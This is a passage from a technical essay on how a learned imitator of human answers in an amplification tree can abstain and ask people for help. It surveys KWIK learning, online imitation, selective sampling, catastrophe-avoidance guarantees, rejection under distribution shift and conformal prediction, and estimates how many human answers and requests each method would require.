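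With 100 candidates and an ε of 1/2,047 (one over the number of nodes in the example tree), this comes to about 419 million answers, which would take more than 100 million hours at 15 minutes each. The answers are reused for every later tree, though, so over a billion runs they average less than half an answer per run.

Christiano has asked whether a tree of N calls forces the error bound down to 1/N. Whether it does depends on the kind of error. If Ĥ assigns a probability of 1/2,047 at every node to a harmful answer that the person would never give, that answer comes up in 63 percent of runs. Reducing this to 5 percent requires an ε twenty times smaller and about 168 billion human answers.

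The bound can be looser when Ĥ's only error is in how often the person gives each answer. If the person says "yes" half the time and Ĥ's predicted probability of "yes" is off by ε, the excess log loss on that question is about 2.9ε² bits. These losses add up over the calls, and a standard inequality limits the distance between the two distributions over whole runs to about ε√N. An ε of 1/905 keeps that distance below 5 percent and requires about 82 million answers. But with the same ε, the harmful answer could come up in nine runs out of ten.

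Christiano suggested to Taylor a remedy for the harmful answers. The system takes the lowest probability that any credible candidate gives to each answer, then scales these probabilities up so that they add to 1. If the good candidate gives an answer zero probability, the system does too, however many calls there are. Otherwise, the answer's probability in each call can be too high by a factor of at most 1 + ε. Over 2,047 calls with an ε of 1/2,047, these factors multiply to at most about 2.7.

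### If no candidate is right

Taylor later came to doubt the whole approach. She was concerned about the number of answers and the assumption that one candidate is correct. She also pointed out that the argument requires the good candidate to make the best possible use of its information, which takes unlimited computation. Real candidates must divide limited computing time among questions. A bad one could use all of its time on questions about bridge tolls and outperform the good candidate on them. If toll questions happen to decide the ranking, the system drops the good candidate.

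The prime counter shows what can happen when the truth isn't among the candidates. Suppose the candidates are all the straight lines that relate the length of a prefix to the logarithm of its count. If answers contain no noise, two answers determine the line, and the learner never abstains again. It answers as confidently at 100 bits, where the line is always wrong, as it does at six. Li and colleagues left open how to adapt KWIK learning to cases where the truth isn't among the candidates.

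A richer class brings back the problem of too many requests. Suppose a person approves a report only if certain boxes on a 40-item checklist are ticked, and the learner must find out which ones. A learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK learner isn't allowed to guess, and according to Li and colleagues it may need on the order of 2²⁰ requests, or about a million.

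Some very simple classes cannot be learned in this setting. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) mentions intervals on a line as an example. If the person rejects only the figures inside one narrow band, an adversary can always come up with another figure that might be in it, so the learner has to keep asking. Useful bounds are hard to prove for anything much beyond short lists of candidates and linear predictors, and a language model is far more complex than either.

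### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, keep the idea of comparing candidates but allow an infinite list, such as every computer program that could describe the person. Each hypothesis starts with a weight, and the weights change as the person answers. At each question, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by weight.
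2. It keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those above it.
3. For each possible answer, it finds the lowest probability that any of these leading hypotheses gives.
4. It gives each answer with that probability, and asks the person with whatever probability is left over.

When the question is whether 91 is prime, one leading hypothesis might predict that the person says "no" with probability 90 percent and "yes" with 10 percent, while another predicts 70 and 30. The imitator uses the lower probability for each answer, so it says "no" 70 percent of the time and "yes" 10 percent, and asks the person the remaining 20 percent. As long as the true hypothesis is among the leaders, the imitator is never more likely to give an answer by itself than the person would be to give that answer.

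If the imitator asks the person with probability θ, the total probability of any answer, from either of them, is at most 1 + θ times what it would be with the person alone. In the example, if the first hypothesis is true, "yes" goes from 10 to 12 percent. An answer that the person would never give still has probability zero, in a tree of any size. Outcomes that depend on many answers are less protected, because the factors multiply along the run. If the request probabilities in one run add up to 0.05, no outcome can become more than about 1.05 times as likely. That again means an average of 0.05/N per call, but the limit now applies to how often the imitator asks for help, rather than how often it makes unnoticed errors.

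The scheme needs the true hypothesis to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings. It also needs α to be well below the true hypothesis's starting weight w, which nobody knows, because the true hypothesis stays among the leaders throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. Some of the results also assume that events don't depend on whether the person or the imitator gave an answer. Unlike earlier guarantees for imitation, none of the results needs a process that restarts after each attempt.

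Cohen and colleagues prove that requests become rarer over time, but the bound is very weak. It limits the expected sum of θ³ over all questions to

A × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of possible answers. For yes-or-no questions with w at 1/100 and α at 1/2,000, this is about 4 × 10¹³. From that alone, we could be sure of an average of at most one request per 2,047-node tree only after about 3 × 10²³ questions. Another of the paper's theorems says that events which are unlikely enough with the person in charge stay unlikely with the imitator. With the same numbers and 2,047 questions, that bound rules nothing out until the event's chance under the person is below one in 10 to the power of 2.4 million.

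The imitator did much better in a toy example. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. About half a million hypotheses describe how the agent might choose. Over 32,768 time steps, of which about 12,300 needed a recommendation, the imitator asked the agent an average of 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. So requests may be few enough to be practical, even though the theorem's limit is too high to show it. However, the true hypothesis was among those the imitator considered, and the agent had only 16 possible recommendations.

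Written answers would be harder. If the imitator applied the rule word by word, and the leading hypotheses overlapped by 99 percent at each word, it would have an 87 percent chance of asking for help at least once in a 200-word answer.

### Settling for the person's usual answer

KWIK learning is hard partly because it requires accurate probabilities, but sometimes a tree needs only the person's most likely answer. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies this easier problem, again with questions that an adversary may choose.

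How often the system asks the person depends on the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the person's most likely and second most likely answers. For each new question, the system compares its current prediction with those of all the candidate predictors that fit the person's earlier replies reasonably well. If any of them differs enough to change which answer is most likely, the system asks the person.

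Suppose there are 100 candidates, and people give their usual answer to every yes-or-no question at least 75 percent of the time, so the margin is at least 0.5. Ignoring constants, the bounds are about 1,800 requests and nine extra errors, however many questions follow. The corresponding figure for Taylor's version is 419 million requests. The extra errors would spoil at most nine trees over the system's lifetime.

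Always giving the usual answer saves requests but, like majority voting, loses the person's variation. When people are nearly evenly split on a question, the margin is tiny, and in the worst case the system passes all such questions on. The number of requests also depends on the eluder dimension, which measures how many questions in a row can each reveal something the earlier ones didn't. This dimension is at most 99 for 100 candidates but, like the star number, can be as large as the number of questions for a very flexible network. Sekhari and colleagues prove a lower bound based on the star number, so some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

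Their bound for imitation learning suits a tree in one respect, because it counts only the small-margin situations that would arise if an ideal expert, who always picked the most likely action, ran the whole process. Small-margin situations that arise only because of the learner's mistakes don't add to the bound.

### Relying on answers to similar questions

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives each answer a probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiplies these over the whole run. This fits a tree in which one bad node can ruin the result. The aim is for both the total extra risk, compared with a human mentor, and the share of questions sent to the mentor to go to zero as the number of questions grows.

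They first prove that this is impossible in general. If the questions fall into many separate sections, and the right answer in one gives no information about the others, a system that rarely asks the mentor has to guess in most of them. In the worst case, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

The predictor can avoid this if the mentor's way of answering belongs to a known class that ordinary online learning can handle, and if knowledge transfers between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call the second assumption local generalization: the loss from using the mentor's answer to a nearby question is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two questions.

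The algorithm mostly follows a standard online learner, which occasionally asks the mentor for help at random. Before it gives an answer, it finds the closest question to which the mentor gave that same answer, and if that question is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor instead. The system still makes mistakes, but each one does little harm because the mentor gave the same answer to a similar question.

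How well this works depends on how many dimensions the questions have. The table gives the order of magnitude for a million questions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions | Questions passed to the mentor | Extra risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 720,000 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 997,000 | 99% |

Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, so the guarantee is of little use for Ĥ unless the questions really vary in only a few ways. Local generalization also needs a representation that puts primes starting with 100100 far from primes ending with 100100. Plaut and colleagues point out that an existing detector for unfamiliar inputs could supply the distances, but the guarantee would then depend on how good that detector is.

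The first paper compares the system with the mentor on the questions that the system's own choices led to. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) instead compares the system with a mentor who was in charge from the start. It proves that any system with the earlier safety guarantee also gets nearly as much reward per step as that mentor would have, even if some actions can't be undone.

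This also requires local generalization for consequences, meaning that if the system borrows an answer from a similar situation, what happens next must be similar to what would have happened with the right answer. Decomposition can easily break this assumption. For example, questions about the writers of two sitcoms look almost the same, but if the system answers one with the name from the other, every later sub-question is about the wrong person.

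### Comparing the tree with the collection

None of the methods so far uses the tree questions in advance, although a designer can collect many of them by running the tree without asking anyone for answers. Goldwasser and colleagues use unlabelled questions like these and get a guarantee even for the intervals that a KWIK learner cannot learn.

Their algorithm trains a predictor on the collected answers, then searches for another predictor that agrees with the first on the collected questions but often disagrees with it on the tree questions. The system abstains wherever the two disagree, and it repeats the search until it finds no more such predictors. One question of an unusual kind might be harmless and would not reveal a problem by itself, but if the tree is full of them and the collection has none, the search can pick them out as a group.

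The guarantee limits the error rate on the tree questions the system answers and how often it abstains on collected questions. For yes-or-no questions and a class with VC dimension d, keeping both rates below ε requires on the order of d/ε² collected answers and as many unlabelled tree questions. With d = 1,000 and ε = 5 percent, that is about 400,000 of each, compared with 20,000 answers for learning without distribution shift.

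The rate of abstention in the tree has no such limit and can exceed the rate on the collection by as much as the total variation distance between the two sets of questions. If one kind of question makes up 0.1 percent of the collection and 20 percent of the tree, the system may hand people about 400 questions per 2,047-node run. In the prime counter, where the collection stops at three bits, it may hand over nearly everything. This is the right response to having no information, but it leaves people to answer most of the tree's questions themselves.

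The method also assumes that people answer a question the same way whether it appears in the training data or as a sub-question, and that some predictor in the class matches their answers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best predictor is wrong 1 percent of the time on both the training questions and the sub-questions, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below something on the order of 10 percent.

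*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends this approach from single questions to whole runs. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, starts with all the candidates that agree with the expert's recorded actions. It lets one of them act, uses a small group of the others as validators, and stops the run as soon as any validator disagrees.

A small group of validators is enough because of a symmetry argument. If 21 candidates are drawn at random from the same pool, the chance that a particular one disagrees before all the others on any run is at most 1 in 21. This also bounds the chance that the other 20, acting as validators, fail to stop the run in time for that candidate. Goel and colleagues use a game between validators and challengers to extend this argument to every candidate in the pool, including the unknown true one.

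If the expert always gives the same answer to the same question and only the final result counts, the number of runs needed is on the order of ln(M)/ε², where M is the number of candidates. With a million candidates and an ε of 5 percent, that is about 5,500 runs, leaving out some large constant factors, and the number doesn't depend on how long the runs are. Treating each step as a separate problem would multiply it by the square of the run length, a factor of about 4.2 million for the example tree. More data is needed if the expert's answers vary. Goel and colleagues prove that the number of labelled examples must then grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, even if each run has only one step, and the bound for their algorithm can grow as fast as 1/ε⁵.

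They also consider letting the expert finish the run once the system stops. Here they bound the cost of the whole run, including the expert's part, so the system can't put the run in a hopeless state and then hand it over.

SeqRejectron is awkward to use on a tree because it needs unlabelled runs from the new environment with the expert in charge, such as dashcam videos that show where a driver went but not how they turned the wheel. In a tree run by people, the questions at depth 3 are what people wrote at depth 2. To collect those questions, the designer would have to pay people to run the tree, and would then have most of those people's answers anyway.

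### Whether the warning signs still work under shift

A designer who builds Ĥ from a language model has no list of candidates that includes a correct one. The usual substitutes are the model's own confidence, disagreement between several models, and a check against held-out human answers. These are easy to compute, but distribution shift can make each of them fail.

Confidence is the least reliable signal for deciding which sub-questions to hand over. Oh and Gobet's models were confidently wrong on prompts that lacked their usual details. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues averaged uncertainty over a whole source of photographs. Doing the same for a source of questions helps a designer decide where to collect more answers, but abstention requires identifying the individual sub-questions that the predictor can't answer reliably.

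In some experiments, disagreement between models has worked as a signal for when to hand over. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Menda and others in which an imitator handed control to the demonstrator whenever the members of an ensemble disagreed enough, and became more robust. But if the members share a mistake because they trained on the same answers, they won't disagree, and the predictor won't hand over the question.

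Conformal prediction uses human answers to set the threshold for handing a question to the person. The designer checks what probability Ĥ gave to the person's actual answer on each of a set of held-out questions, and picks a cut-off that 95 percent of those answers pass. In use, Ĥ lists every answer that passes the cut-off. If there is exactly one, it outputs that answer, and otherwise it hands the question to the person. The list contains the person's answer about 95 percent of the time, however accurate Ĥ is, but only if the new questions come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

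The questions in a tree don't come from the same distribution as the held-out questions. In the earlier example, one kind of question makes up 0.1 percent of the collection and 20 percent of the tree. If the lists missed the person's answer on every question of this kind, they could still include it for 95 percent of the held-out questions, but for only about 76 percent of the questions in the tree. The designer can correct for the shift by weighting the held-out answers by T(x)/C(x). Like the weighted training described earlier, this requires a collection that covers the kinds of questions in the tree and a good estimate of the ratio.

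Comparing whole groups of questions seems more promising. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and then mixed in capitals. A version of their method that uses no labels kept accuracy high and rejected mostly capitals, which it could do because it processed the new images as a group. But capitals are much easier to tell apart from lower-case letters than subtly odd sub-questions are from ordinary ones.

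Some trees would need an extremely good warning signal. If Ĥ is wrong on 1 percent of the 2,047 nodes and any error makes the root answer wrong, the signal must catch about 99.8 percent of the errors to keep the chance of failure below 5 percent. In the earlier toy model, where each wrong sub-answer makes the answer above it wrong with probability 0.4, the root is already right about 96 percent of the time, and a signal that catches half the errors cuts the failures roughly in half. I expect abstention to be much more useful in the second kind of tree.

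### What abstention costs in a tree

If Ĥ abstains on even 1 percent of questions, a 2,047-node run produces about 20 requests, which take about five hours at 15 minutes each. For half of all runs to finish without a request, Ĥ could abstain on only about one question in 3,000.

Unlike with counterfactual oversight, the user also has to wait, because a node can't finish until the person replies, and neither can any node above it. Requests at the same depth can go to different people at once, but requests along one branch must be answered one after another. In a tree with 11 levels, that could mean 11 waits of 15 minutes, or almost three hours. Cohen and colleagues mention a method by Hoque and others (2021) that groups requests. Once it starts sending them, it continues until the estimated error falls below a second, lower threshold. This takes more requests in total but interrupts people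 less often.

In HCH the person at each node has help, so a person who receives a question may not be able to answer it alone. If they split it in two, both parts go back to Ĥ, which may abstain again. Suppose it abstains on each part with probability q. The expected number of requests to people, including the first, is then 1 + 2q + (2q)² and so on, down to the leaves. If q is 0.3, the total is at most 2.5. If q is 0.6 and there are eight levels left, it is about 21. If Ĥ abstains on everything in that part of the tree, people have to answer all 511 questions.

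A high q is likely in exactly these places, because the sub-questions of an unfamiliar question are often unfamiliar too. Requests will therefore tend to cluster, so an average of 20 per run could mean none in most runs and hundreds in a few.

The system could avoid the wait by sending "no answer" up to the parent node. The program that stood in for the person in the 2018 amplification experiments did something similar when it returned a question mark. But a person who gets no answer might ask a different question or give up, so the tree would no longer run as it would with people at every node. Ĥ would also need training on transcripts with some sub-answers missing.

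In the prime counter, abstention fails completely if Ĥ has learned only from prefixes of up to three bits. Ĥ rightly abstains at 100100, and the person who gets the question asks for the counts below 1001000 and 1001001. Ĥ abstains on both of those and on everything below them. If each person needs both sub-answers before replying, the request at 100100 leads to about 4 × 10²⁸ requests.
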